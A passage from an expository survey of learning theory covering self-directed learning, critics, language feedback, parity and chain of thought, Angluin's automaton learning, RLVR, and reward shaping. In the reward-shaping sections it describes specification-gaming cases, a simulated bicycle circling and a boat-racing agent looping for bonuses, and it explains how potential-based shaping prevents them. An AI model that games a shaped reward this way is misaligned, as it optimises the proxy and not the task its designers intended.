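A learner that picks its own examples has one advantage over a teacher: it knows what it is still unsure of. In *The Power of Self-Directed Learning*, Goldman and Sloan (1994) studied a learner that chooses an item, predicts its label, and finds out whether it was right. They counted only its wrong predictions. As Devulapalli and Hanneke (2024) explain, this amounts to not counting the learner's questions when it already knows the answer.

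By this measure, a learner can find the melting point with one mistake. It starts at the bottom of the scale, goes up in steps of 0.001, and predicts "solid" every time, so it is wrong only when the metal melts. This may take a thousand tests. The halving method needs only ten, but the learner has no good reason to predict one result over the other, so it will be wrong about five times on average and could be wrong all ten times.

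Ben-David and Eiron (1998) proved in *Self-Directed Learning and Its Relation to the VC-Dimension and to Teacher-Directed Learning* that this trade-off is general, so an algorithm that asks fewer questions necessarily makes more mistakes. A teacher may therefore save a learner many tests but few mistakes, or the reverse, and the benefit depends on which matters more in the task. For example, fewer tests would help a chemist who pays for every sample, while fewer mistakes would be more useful for a robot that breaks something whenever it is wrong.

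Goldman and Sloan found that self-directed learners can make surprisingly few mistakes. With the 100 keys, for example, the learner can predict "no" for each key and be wrong at most once. But Ben-David and Eiron showed that for any gap, however large, there is a task on which the self-directed learner does worse than the taught learner by that much. Their result doesn't show that such tasks are common.

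Later researchers proved that, in the worst case, a learner that expects helpful examples and agrees with its teacher on how to interpret them needs no more examples than a self-directed learner makes mistakes. But if there are finitely many items and the learner can ask about every one, it will eventually identify the rule without a teacher, so these results only concern how efficiently it learns.

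### Agents that search for a goal

An agent that acts in the world usually has to reach a situation before it can learn about it, and it may receive no reward until it reaches its goal. In 1991 Whitehead, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, calculated how long an agent takes to reach its goal with and without help.

He studied an idealised class of tasks. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Each action always has the same effect, and the agent can undo it with one more action. The goal is never more than *k* steps away. Except at the edge of the space, the number of actions that lead closer to the goal is the same in every state, as are the number that lead away and the number that do neither.

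Whitehead's agent uses Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*, which estimates the future reward from taking that action. After each step it updates the entry:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *s*′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and α sets how fast the agent learns. Every entry starts at zero, and *r* is zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so each update before then replaces a zero with a zero. The agent therefore learns nothing from its failures and moves at random until it reaches the goal.

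What matters then is whether random moves tend to lead towards the goal or away from it. If more than half of the moves that change the distance lead away, the expected search time grows exponentially with *k*. Applying Whitehead's random walk to a goal ten steps away, with every move changing the distance except at the edge, gives these expected search times:

| Share of moves that lead away | Steps needed when *k* = 20 | Steps needed when *k* = 100 |
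|---|---|---|
| 50% | 310 | 1,910 |
| 51% | about 440 | about 22,000 |
| 55% | about 2,500 | about 25 billion |

The shortest solution is ten steps in every case, so the agent takes longer in the larger space only because it has more states to wander through. In a space like a flat grid, the number of states grows with the square of *k*, so the search time is exponential in the square root of the number of states. Whitehead calls this "moderately exponential". He expected many real tasks, such as assembling an engine by fitting parts together at random, to have more wrong moves than right ones.

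His first remedy is a critic that watches the agent. After each action, with some probability, the critic gives a small reward if the action was the best one and a small punishment if it was not. The agent records this feedback in a separate table and adds it to its *Q* values when choosing an action. In the worst case, it needs feedback on every action in every state. For a given depth *k*, this takes time at most proportional to the number of states, even if the critic comments only occasionally.

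The critic's verdict comes after the agent has left the state, so it helps only if the agent returns there. If the critic comments on every move and the agent can immediately undo bad ones, the search time no longer depends on the size of the space. In the 55% case, each attempt at a step succeeds 45% of the time, and each failure takes two moves, the bad move and its reversal. The agent then needs about 34 moves on average to reach the goal, instead of 25 billion.

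The other remedy is for the learner to watch other agents and learn from their experience as if it were its own. Whitehead's analysis of this method is more qualified than the summary he gives in his abstract, where he writes that it, too, makes search time at most linear in the number of states. If all the agents are beginners, a group of *n* divides the search time by roughly *n*, so a hundred of them would still need about 250 million steps each in the 55% case. To escape exponential growth, the learner has to watch a skilled agent, and it has to give up and start again when it gets lost, because an expert rarely visits the places where a beginner ends up. The simulated agent in Gelpi and colleagues' experiment, which starved after learning only from an expert's games, had a similar problem.

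These results rest on generous assumptions. The critic must know the best action in every state, and a poor critic will bias the learner towards bad actions. The watcher must correctly identify the state, action and reward of any agent it observes. Whitehead reports that both methods tolerated some noise and missing feedback in simulations.

The untaught agent is also unusually weak, because it keeps no record of where it has been. In Whitehead's tasks every action is predictable and reversible, so an agent with a map could try each action in each state once and then undo it. With *b* actions per state, this would take at most 2*b* moves per state, so the total is also linear in the number of states, and no critic is needed. Better memory can therefore remove much of the exponential search time that Whitehead attributes to learning alone. An agent with a map still can't match the 34 moves,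 because without guidance it may have to visit most of the states before it finds the goal.

### Learning from language feedback

Whitehead's critic can only approve or disapprove, whereas a critic who gives feedback in words can also explain what was wrong and how to fix it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that tries an action, reads text about it, and never sees the reward directly.

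The agent considers many hypotheses, each a full description of how the task works. After each attempt, it eliminates the hypotheses that conflict with the feedback. Suppose the task is to find a hidden string of 20 zeros and ones, which has 1,048,576 possibilities. If the agent learns only that its guess was wrong, it can eliminate one string. If it instead learns which digits were wrong, it can eliminate every string but one, and it can be right on the second attempt by flipping those digits.

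Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of such tasks with the transfer eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which the agent is unsure how good each attempt will be, even after feedback on the earlier ones. They calculate it for a chain of reasoning with *L* steps and *m* options at each step. The keypad has the same form, with four buttons (*m* = 4) and a twenty-press code (*L* = 20).

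| Feedback on each attempt | The dimension grows at most as | On the keypad |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence was right | *m*ᴸ | about 1.1 trillion |
| Where the first mistake was | *m* × *L* | about 80 |
| Where the first mistake was, and the correction | *L* | about 20 |
| The whole correct sequence | a constant | about 1 |

Knowing where the first mistake was lets the agent work on one press at a time, as the graded series of doors did. A correction saves it from trying the buttons. The biggest improvement, from a trillion to 80, comes from the least informative help beyond the reward itself, and it turns a task that no feasible amount of practice would solve into an easy one. None of this depends on words, since a light that showed the position of the first mistake would work just as well.

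The guarantees of Xu and colleagues require the true description of the task to be among the agent's hypotheses. The agent must also be able to work out which actions would be rewarded under any given hypothesis, and to judge whether a piece of feedback is consistent with that hypothesis. The feedback may contain errors, but on average the true hypothesis must fit it at least as well as any other. The agent can't learn anything if the feedback is random text.

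Xu and colleagues prove that learning from language is no harder by their measure than learning from reward if the feedback also lets the agent tell apart any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. Feedback that fails this condition can still be useful. If a teacher only names the best action, the agent may never learn how good the others are, but it doesn't need to. The transfer eluder dimension can be infinite in this case, so a task with a high value is not necessarily hard.

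Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps all the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward under any remaining hypothesis, and either does well or learns that the hypothesis was wrong. After *T* attempts, the total reward the agent has missed grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4), so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

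Xu and colleagues also tested a version of HELiX in which a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposed the hypotheses and scored the actions. In Battleship and Minesweeper, with up to 20 turns per game, this version earned more reward than the same model did when it reasoned to a single hypothesis and action each turn. But both players received the same feedback, such as a report of hits and misses, so the experiment compared ways of using feedback, not language with reward. A guarantee for the ideal algorithm also may not hold for a language model that samples only a few hypotheses and may misjudge them.

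## Is anything learnable only with a teacher's intermediate steps?

Computer scientists have proved that some tasks are nearly impossible to learn from questions and final answers alone, but easy to learn when a teacher also shows the intermediate steps. These proofs are the strongest formal case that instruction can make an unlearnable task learnable, but each covers only certain kinds of learner or relies on an unproven assumption about cryptography.

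### The parity problem

The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of, say, 100 random bits. Ten of the positions matter, and the label is "odd" or "even" depending on how many of those ten contain a one. The learner sees strings with their labels but doesn't know which positions matter.

There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100. Each labelled string rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 60 examples are almost always enough to leave only the right one. The hard part is finding it, and the learner can't tell when a wrong guess is nearly right.

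Suppose the learner has nine positions right and one wrong, so it counts one bit that it should ignore and ignores one that it should count. Its prediction is then correct only when those two bits are equal, which is half the time. A guess with all ten positions wrong is also correct half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner therefore can't use accuracy to find out which of its positions are right until all of them are. A trainer who rewarded successive approximations, as Skinner did, would have none to reward.

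Suppose a teacher gives the running parity after each relevant bit in a string. The first value is a copy of the first relevant bit, so with 20 worked examples, the learner can compare the 20 first values with the bits at each of the 100 positions. The right position matches every time, and any given wrong position has less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The second value differs from the first exactly when the second relevant bit is a one, so the learner can find that bit by comparing the changes with the bits at the 99 remaining positions. The learner repeats this for the other relevant bits. All ten steps take at most 955 comparisons, with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of any mistake.

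### Transformers with and without the steps

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent rather than by searching through candidates one by one. Each update shifts the network's weights in the direction that most reduces its average error (the gradient). Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied what gradient descent can learn about parity with and without a teacher's steps. A transformer is the type of network inside most language models, and a chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer.

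Without the steps, the gradient contains almost no information about the hidden set. Any two parities are uncorrelated, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever set is correct. Kim and Suzuki assume that the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to the length of the string, *d*, and that each gradient contains a small error. They prove that with exponentially many examples, even an exponentially small error can hide the difference between the gradients for different sets. No method that uses a polynomial number of gradients (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of *d*) can then do noticeably better than giving the same neutral answer to every string.

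With the intermediate steps, the transformer can learn the parity in one update. Kim and Suzuki's teacher arranges the steps like a knockout tournament, giving the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of groups of four, then of groups of eight. During training, the transformer receives the correct earlier values before it predicts each new one (teacher forcing). At first it gives every position equal weight. The gradient for each step depends on how well the correct value matches the parity of each pair of earlier values. The right pair matches in all *n* examples, while for a wrong pair the matches and mismatches mostly cancel, leaving an excess of only about √*n*. If *n* is somewhat larger than *d*², a single large update shifts the weight onto the right pair for every step at once.

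The proven gap is much smaller when the number of examples isn't exponential. With *d*¹² examples, which is 10²⁴ for a 100-bit string, the theorem guarantees only that the learner without steps needs more than about *d*^¼ updates, or about three, ignoring constants. The true number may be far higher. Kim and Suzuki also built the rule for combining two bits into their transformer, so it only had to learn which bits to combine.

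A second theorem covers training without teacher forcing, where the transformer has to build each step on its own earlier outputs. It then needs log₂ *k* updates for *k* relevant bits, or five for 32 relevant bits. Training still compares every step with the teacher's correct value, so the transformer is not learning alone. The result also depends on a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones are reliable, because errors would otherwise build up along the chain.

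Kim and Suzuki tested these ideas on 64-bit strings with 32 relevant bits and 100,000 examples. A transformer trained only on final answers stayed at chance, and adding layers didn't help. Grading the steps without teacher forcing or the filter improved the early steps but never the final answer. With either one, the transformer solved the problem.

Another weakness of the impossibility theorem is that it lets an adversary choose the errors in the gradient. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, replaced the adversary with ordinary random noise. They proved that a standard network with one hidden layer needs a number of updates exponential in the number of relevant bits. This holds for any particular parity, including the parity of the whole string. Such a network can represent the parity with one more hidden unit than there are relevant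 bits, so the difficulty lies in training. But with ordinary settings, their guarantee applies only once there are hundreds of relevant bits.

Networks can learn small parities without intermediate steps. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits, with up to four relevant bits. With a suitable learning rate, every kind succeeded within 100,000 updates in at least a fifth of the runs. The error usually stayed at chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but Barak and colleagues show that the network was making progress during the plateau. An untrained network's gradient is very slightly different for the relevant bits, so training slowly amplifies them long before the accuracy improves. The number of updates needed still grew roughly like the number of bits raised to a multiple of *k*, the number of relevant bits, so learning a parity of ten relevant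 bits out of 100 would take too many updates to be practical.

### Which learners face the barrier

A student who knows some algebra can solve the 100-bit problem without being shown any intermediate steps. Let *s*₁ be 1 if the first position matters and 0 if it doesn't, and so on up to *s*₁₀₀. A string with ones only at positions 3, 8 and 20 and the label "odd" gives the equation *s*₃ + *s*₈ + *s*₂₀ = 1, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. About 110 random examples nearly always determine all 100 unknowns. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to cancel unknowns, then finds their values in about a million operations, a fraction of a second on a computer.

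Gradient descent misses this solution because it averages over examples, whereas elimination combines individual ones. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove that a network trained on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity, if its designers choose the starting weights carefully enough. These weights make the network imitate the other algorithm, and the designers can choose them without knowing which parity is correct. The result does not hold for training on averages over large batches with some noise. Nobody trains networks from such contrived starting points, but the theorem shows that neural networks can in principle learn parity without a teacher's steps.

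Elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because one false equation can spoil the solution. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a set of 100 equations is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries. A computer could still solve the 100-bit problem by drawing new sets until one produced a solution that fitted most of the other examples. With 1,000 bits, the chance of an error-free set falls to about one in 10⁴⁶. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe noisy parity needs a number of operations that grows like *d* to a power proportional to *k*, even with very little noise. They also report that several cryptographic schemes depend on this assumption, which no one has proved.

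*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) gives a still stronger case. It considers rules that write one bit at a time. Each new bit is 1 if a weighted sum of recent bits is at least zero, and the last bit is the answer. If a teacher shows every bit, each one gives the learner a simple inequality about the weights, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds weights that satisfy them all. If the teacher shows only the last bit, a modest number of examples is still enough in principle to predict the answer well, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing.

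The argument is that some of these rules can decrypt messages. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of the secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can make unlimited examples by encrypting zeros and ones. An efficient program that learned to predict the decrypted bit from these examples would break the encryption. Unlike the parity results, this result applies to any efficient learning program, not just gradient descent. The only serious doubt is whether the encryption is secure.

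In all these cases the final answers already contain enough information, and the teacher's steps make it feasible to extract. But noise can remove nearly all of that information from the answers. If a teacher slips at one step in twenty and carries the mistake forward, a ten-step chain ends in the wrong answer about 33% of the time. With 50 steps and a slip at one step in four, the final answer is right half the time, plus less than one part in a thousand trillion. A learner would then need an astronomical number of examples to learn from the answers alone, but could still learn from the steps.

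### Teachers who show different steps

Two good teachers may reach the same answer through different intermediate steps. For example, the bits in a ten-bit parity problem can be added in about 3.6 million different orders. Joshi and colleagues ask whether a learner can still learn when each example comes from a teacher who uses a different order, the teachers make random mistakes, and the learner isn't told which teacher gave which example.

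The learner can still find the relevant bits by ignoring the order of the steps. Whenever the running parity changes, the latest relevant bit was a one (unless the teacher slipped), so the learner can estimate roughly how many relevant bits were ones by counting the changes in a chain. Only the relevant positions correlate with this total. The learner needs about *k* log *d* examples this way, compared with about log *d* from a single consistent teacher. Joshi and colleagues saw the same pattern in transformers trained on noise-free 100-bit strings. The transformers reached full accuracy with randomly ordered steps, but the number of examples they needed rose almost in proportion to *k*, while with one fixed order it hardly rose.

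Intermediate steps don't always help as they do with parity. For rules that produce one bit at a time, each from a weighted sum, Joshi and colleagues prove that steps from two teachers can be useless even when every step is correct and the learner knows which teacher wrote it. In their construction, the first teacher handles only the questions whose answer is 0 and writes the same steps for all of them, and the second does likewise for the questions whose answer is 1. The learner therefore gets no information from the steps beyond the answer, although steps from either teacher for all the questions would have been enough.

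Such a learner can still imitate each teacher separately and write two chains for a new question. One of them will very probably be right, but the learner can't tell which. In pass@k terms, it has good coverage but poor accuracy, and someone able to check the chains could pick out the right one.

Joshi and colleagues also show that the learner can avoid this difficulty by choosing its questions, so that it doesn't see each teacher only on questions where that teacher has nothing useful to show. In each round, the learner picks a small batch of questions and gets steps for all of them from a single teacher, who may change from round to round. It learns a rough rule from each batch, picks more of the questions that its rules get wrong, and finally combines the rules by vote. The number of worked solutions it needs from any one teacher doesn't depend on the target accuracy, though the number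 of rounds grows slowly as the target rises.

### Practice with a checked final answer

People seldom write out every step for a language model to copy, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards only a correct final answer. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when that reward is enough. They assume the model already has the skills it needs and has to learn which one to use at each step. Training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

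What matters is the "task-advantage ratio" of each choice:

ρ = P(correct answer | the model makes this choice at this step) / P(correct answer | it makes another choice).

On average, training makes a choice more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose the right choice at every step has a ρ of at least 1 + α, for some fixed positive α, and every wrong choice has a ρ below 1. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the model then learns the whole chain, and that the number of updates this takes grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. Learning also takes longer if α is small or if the model seldom makes the right choices at the start.

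In effect, the condition requires partly correct reasoning to raise the chance of a correct answer. Suppose the model sometimes recovers from its mistakes, so that each wrong step only halves that chance. An attempt with three wrong steps then still succeeds one time in eight. Getting any one step right doubles the chance of success regardless of the other steps, so α is 1 for a chain of any length.

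Partly correct reasoning doesn't help with parity. Barzilai and colleagues imagine a model that goes through the *d* bits and chooses at random whether to count each one. A right choice about one bit makes a difference only if the other *d* − 1 choices are also right, so α is 1/2^(*d*−1). For 20 bits, a right choice about one bit raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to about 50.0001%. For 100 bits, α is about 10⁻³⁰, and learning would take far too many attempts to be practical.

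Practice can also lead a model to a wrong method. In another of their examples, the model reads a prompt, "1" or "2", and writes two digits. Writing "1, 1" always earns the reward, but "2, 2" also earns it when the prompt is "1". Let *p* be the model's initial probability of writing "1" at each step. If it starts with "1", it succeeds with probability *p*, since the second digit must also be "1". If it starts with "2", it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)/2, since the second digit must be "2" and "2, 2" is rewarded for only half the prompts. Starting with "1" is better only if *p* is greater than 1/3. Above that value, training leads to a perfect score. Below it, the model learns to always write "2, 2", which earns the reward half the time.

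More practice of the same kind would not help the second model. A teacher could help by showing it "1, 1" a few times. A designer might also help by making it explore more, since the checker would have rewarded "1, 1" on every prompt. The two models differ only in where they started, which may help explain why RLVR works much better on some base models than on others.

Barzilai and colleagues doubt that exponential difficulty like that of parity is common when language models reason. They argue that wrong steps usually make a wrong answer more likely and that models often recover from a few mistakes. This is plausible for school mathematics, where a half-right solution is often easy to repair, but they haven't measured the ratio in a real language model and leave open how to do so. Their analysis also can't show whether practice creates new skills, because it assumes that the model starts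 with them all.

### A teacher who answers questions

A teacher can also make a hard task easy without showing any steps. The classic example is learning finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed number of internal states, then accept or reject the string. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used an early form of the decryption argument to show that no efficient algorithm can learn automata in general from random labelled strings, assuming that problems such as breaking RSA encryption are hard. But Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm learns any automaton efficiently if a teacher answers two kinds of question.

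Take a lock with two buttons, A and B. It is open whenever the number of A presses so far is a multiple of three, and B does nothing. The learner knows only that the lock is some finite automaton. It can ask whether a particular sequence of presses leaves the lock open (a membership query). It can also propose a complete description of the lock and ask whether it is right, and if it isn't, the teacher has to give a sequence for which it fails (an equivalence query). Angluin's algorithm proceeds as follows:

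1. The learner asks about short sequences. The lock is open before any press and after B, and shut after A, AA and AB.
2. It proposes the simplest machine that fits, with two states, open and shut, in which pressing A shuts the lock for good.
3. The teacher replies that this is wrong, because AAA leaves the lock open.
4. The learner had treated A and AA as equivalent, since both leave the lock shut. But one more A opens the lock after AA and not after A, so they must be different states.
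5. It asks what one more A does after each of the other sequences, sorts them into three states, and proposes a new machine. The teacher confirms it.

The method works because two histories lead to the same state only if every possible continuation gives the same result after both. Each failed proposal reveals at least one state that the learner had missed, so the learner needs at most *n* proposals for an automaton with *n* states. The number of membership queries is polynomial in the number of states, the number of symbols, and the length of the teacher's longest counterexample.

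The teacher never explains how the lock works, and a learner who had the lock could do without the teacher. It could answer the membership queries itself by resetting the lock and pressing the buttons. Angluin pointed out that random testing can replace the equivalence queries, though the machine learned this way is probably almost right instead of certainly right. Similarly, a learner can find the metal's melting point by choosing its own test temperatures. In the cryptographic version, though, the learner makes a membership query by asking for a message of its choice to be decrypted, and only the owner of the key can answer.

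Parity also becomes easy if the learner can choose which strings to ask about. It needs only 101 of them, a first string and 100 more that each flip a different bit of the first. Flipping a bit changes the label exactly when that bit matters. If some answers are wrong, the learner can flip each bit in several different strings and go with the majority. So even noisy parity is hard only for a learner that can't choose its examples.

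### Where the steps come from

A teacher who can give the running parity of the ten relevant bits must know which bits they are, and could name them instead, so the learner would need no examples. Intermediate steps are useful when the learner can learn only from worked examples, as in training a transformer, or when the teacher can carry out a procedure but can't describe it.

The teacher in these proofs also has an unusual advantage, because it made the puzzle and so knows the solution. The experimenter chose the hidden bits, and the owner of the secret key generated that key. Nobody constructed the open problems of mathematics or biology from a known solution, so a teacher there must first find the steps or learn them from someone who did.

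Most of the steps that language models learn from come from people who found or learned them earlier. Joshi and colleagues list school exercises, olympiad solutions and online forums among the sources of one large collection of worked mathematics. When nobody has written the steps down, a model can try to produce them itself and keep the attempts that reach a correct answer. According to Barzilai and colleagues' analysis, this works if partly correct attempts succeed more often than wrong ones. A teacher who knows only the beginning of a solution can reveal that part and let the model learn the rest by practice.

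A learner without a teacher can sometimes experiment instead. To learn parity, it can flip one input bit at a time and see which bits affect the output. But a scientist who can't choose the inputs, and whose partial theories predict no better than chance, would face the same problem as a parity learner without a teacher, and no colleague would know the intermediate steps either.

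## How does reward shaping guide a learner, and when does it mislead it?

In a parity problem, no wrong guess scores better than any other, so a teacher has no progress to reward. Progress is easier to reward in most tasks. For example, a designer can usually tell when a robot has moved closer to its target, and can reward it for that. These extra rewards can turn a hopeless search into a short one, but they can also train the agent to do something other than the task.

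### From animal training to robots

Skinner shaped his pigeons by changing which behaviour earned food. Robotics researchers tried something similar in the 1980s when they trained a simulated controller to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the pole's length or mass to see whether the controller could benefit from a well-chosen sequence of tasks.

In 1992, Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto presented shaping as a way to speed up reinforcement learning. From 1994, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti applied the idea to robots. In one project, they translated an expert's instructions into rewards that a real robot received as it worked. Also in 1994, Maja Matarić treated shaping as designing a more complex reward function.

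Her use of the word is now the usual one in computer science, and it differs from Skinner's. An animal trainer raises the requirement for a reward, so a pigeon that gets no more food for turning has to try something closer to a peck. In reinforcement learning the task usually stays the same and the designer adds rewards to it. An agent that gets an extra reward for turning can go on collecting it for as long as training lasts. (A designer can also make the task itself easier for a while, as training wheels do. Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, took that route.)

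### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first the agent earned a reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

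Circling was a sensible thing to learn given that reward. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres and a distant goal, the agent moves 60 metres closer to the goal in half of each lap and 60 metres away in the other half. It is rewarded for moving closer and loses nothing for moving away, so each lap earns the same reward as 60 metres of real progress. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a similar failure in a boat-racing game that rewarded the agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly and never finished the race.

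The obvious fix for the bicycle is to penalize the agent for moving away from the goal as much as it is rewarded for moving closer, so that a full lap gives no net reward.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state seems. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it gets an extra reward of

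*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

on top of the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor of the task. The potential works like height on a hillside. The agent earns a reward for climbing and pays it back on the way down.

Ng and colleagues proved that this extra reward never changes which policies are best, whatever potential the designer chooses. A short way to see why is to add up the extra rewards for an agent that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, discounting the later ones as usual:

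[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(*s*₁) and γ²Φ(*s*₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all the terms cancel in this way except the first and the last. The last term is zero if the designer gives every final state a potential of zero. In a task with no end, it shrinks to zero as the power of γ grows. The sum is then −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same total from the extra reward, so the ranking of the policies cannot change.

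A small corridor, adapted from an example by Klassen, shows the difference between this rule and a naive bonus. The corridor has four positions, with the goal just beyond the fourth. The agent starts at position 1 and loses 1 point for each move between positions. The final move into the goal earns 100 points, and there is no discounting.

If the designer adds 3 points for each step forward between positions, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still costs 1. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal a potential of 0, a step forward again earns 2 points, but a step back costs 4.

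| What the agent does | Original task | With the naive bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Goes from 1 to 2 and back once, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Does so 10 times, then goes to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| Does so 100 times, then goes to the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

With the naive bonus, the agent gains a point on every round trip, so it scores higher the longer it puts off reaching the goal. The potential-based bonus always adds exactly 9 points to the agent's total from the original task, so going straight to the goal remains best.

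Whether the naive bonus misleads an agent depends on details that a designer may not think to check, such as the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 points and going straight to the goal about 103, so the agent still heads for the goal. If γ is 0.999, going back and forth is worth about 501 points and going straight to the goal about 106, so the agent never reaches the goal.

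This also explains the limited sense in which Ng and colleagues call the potential form necessary. Unless the designer knows something more about the task, any other change to the rewards may lead to worse policies, except multiplying them all by a positive number. In a particular task, such as the corridor with γ at 0.99, another bonus may be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes that leave the best policies the same in a given task.

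The factor γ in the formula is easy to leave out. If the agent discounts by 0.9 and the designer rewards the difference in potential without γ, a step forward earns 3 points and the step back loses only 2.7 in discounted terms. The agent then gains a little on each round trip, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Shaping as a first guess

The theorem covers where learning should end, and *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains what happens during learning. Wiewiora compared two agents that use Q-learning, as Whitehead's did, and so keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*). The first receives the extra reward *F*. The second receives no extra reward, but its table starts with Φ(*s*) added to every entry for state *s*. He proved that if the two agents have the same experiences, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

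The first agent corrects an entry in proportion to the error

*r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

The second agent's table already includes the potentials. Its estimate for the next state is higher by Φ(*s*′), and the entry it subtracts is higher by Φ(*s*), so its error is the same as the first agent's. The potential also raises the values of all actions in a state equally, so it doesn't change which one looks best. Under almost every common rule for choosing actions, the two agents will behave identically.

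Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to giving the learner an initial guess of each state's value, which practice gradually corrects. A good guess speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, but with enough practice the learner ends up with the same behavior either way. Any other kind of bonus can change the task itself, in which case more practice makes the agent better at the wrong task.

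The best possible guess for each state is its true value, which is the most an agent can earn from there. In the corridor, these values are 97, 98, 99 and 100 points for positions 1 to 4. If the designer uses them as potentials, every step towards the goal, including the last, earns 0 points, and every step back loses 2. The agent no longer has to plan ahead, because the immediate reward shows which move is right. But a designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train the agent.

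Ng and colleagues therefore used rough estimates. In one of their grid worlds, a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, so they estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose each time it collected one.

A bad guess can slow learning severely. Wiewiora points out that when the initial values are too low, an agent may need exponentially many steps to find the goal even once. When they are too high, the agent keeps trying new actions because they look better than those it has already tried. In an environment without randomness, it then finds the goal in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. By the theorem, the best policy stays the same whatever the guess, but an agent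 may run out of time before finding it.

Suppose the potential for the keypad with the twenty-press code is the number of correct presses so far. The agent can then find the code one press at a time, as it could with the graded series of doors. The goal is still to open the door, but only someone who knew the code could have written that potential. An extra reward that doesn't change the goal can therefore still supply everything the learner was missing.

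### How much a good guess saves

A much rougher guess can still be useful. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that even the best general exploration method must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. They calculated how many states an agent can skip if its estimate of each state's value is right to within a known factor β.

Gupta and colleagues use the estimate without adding *F* to the reward. Their agent explores by giving itself a bonus for each action, which shrinks the more often it has tried that action. Their method makes this bonus smaller where the estimate is low, and caps the value the agent assigns to any state at β times the estimate.

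Suppose the agent is at a junction from which it could earn 10 points. One passage leads to a state with an estimated value of 4, and β is 1.5. That state can be worth at most 6, so the agent stops taking the passage once it has tried it often enough to know where it leads. If the passage is the only way into the rooms beyond, the agent never has to explore them.

Gupta and colleagues bound the total reward that the agent misses over *T* attempts. The bound's main term grows with the square root of the product of *T* and the number of states the agent cannot rule out. If the estimate rules out half the maze, the agent needs about half as many attempts to reach the same average missed reward per attempt.

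In small simulated mazes, the method helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the estimate ruled out the other half. It helped much less when the agent started at one end, since all exploration then led the same way. Errors of up to 50% in the estimate made little difference, but very large errors slowed learning, especially in mazes with only a few routes to the goal.

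Gupta and colleagues made these estimates by multiplying the correct values by random factors. The experiments show how much an approximately correct answer helps, but a designer facing a new task still needs a way to find one.

### Potentials from vision-language models

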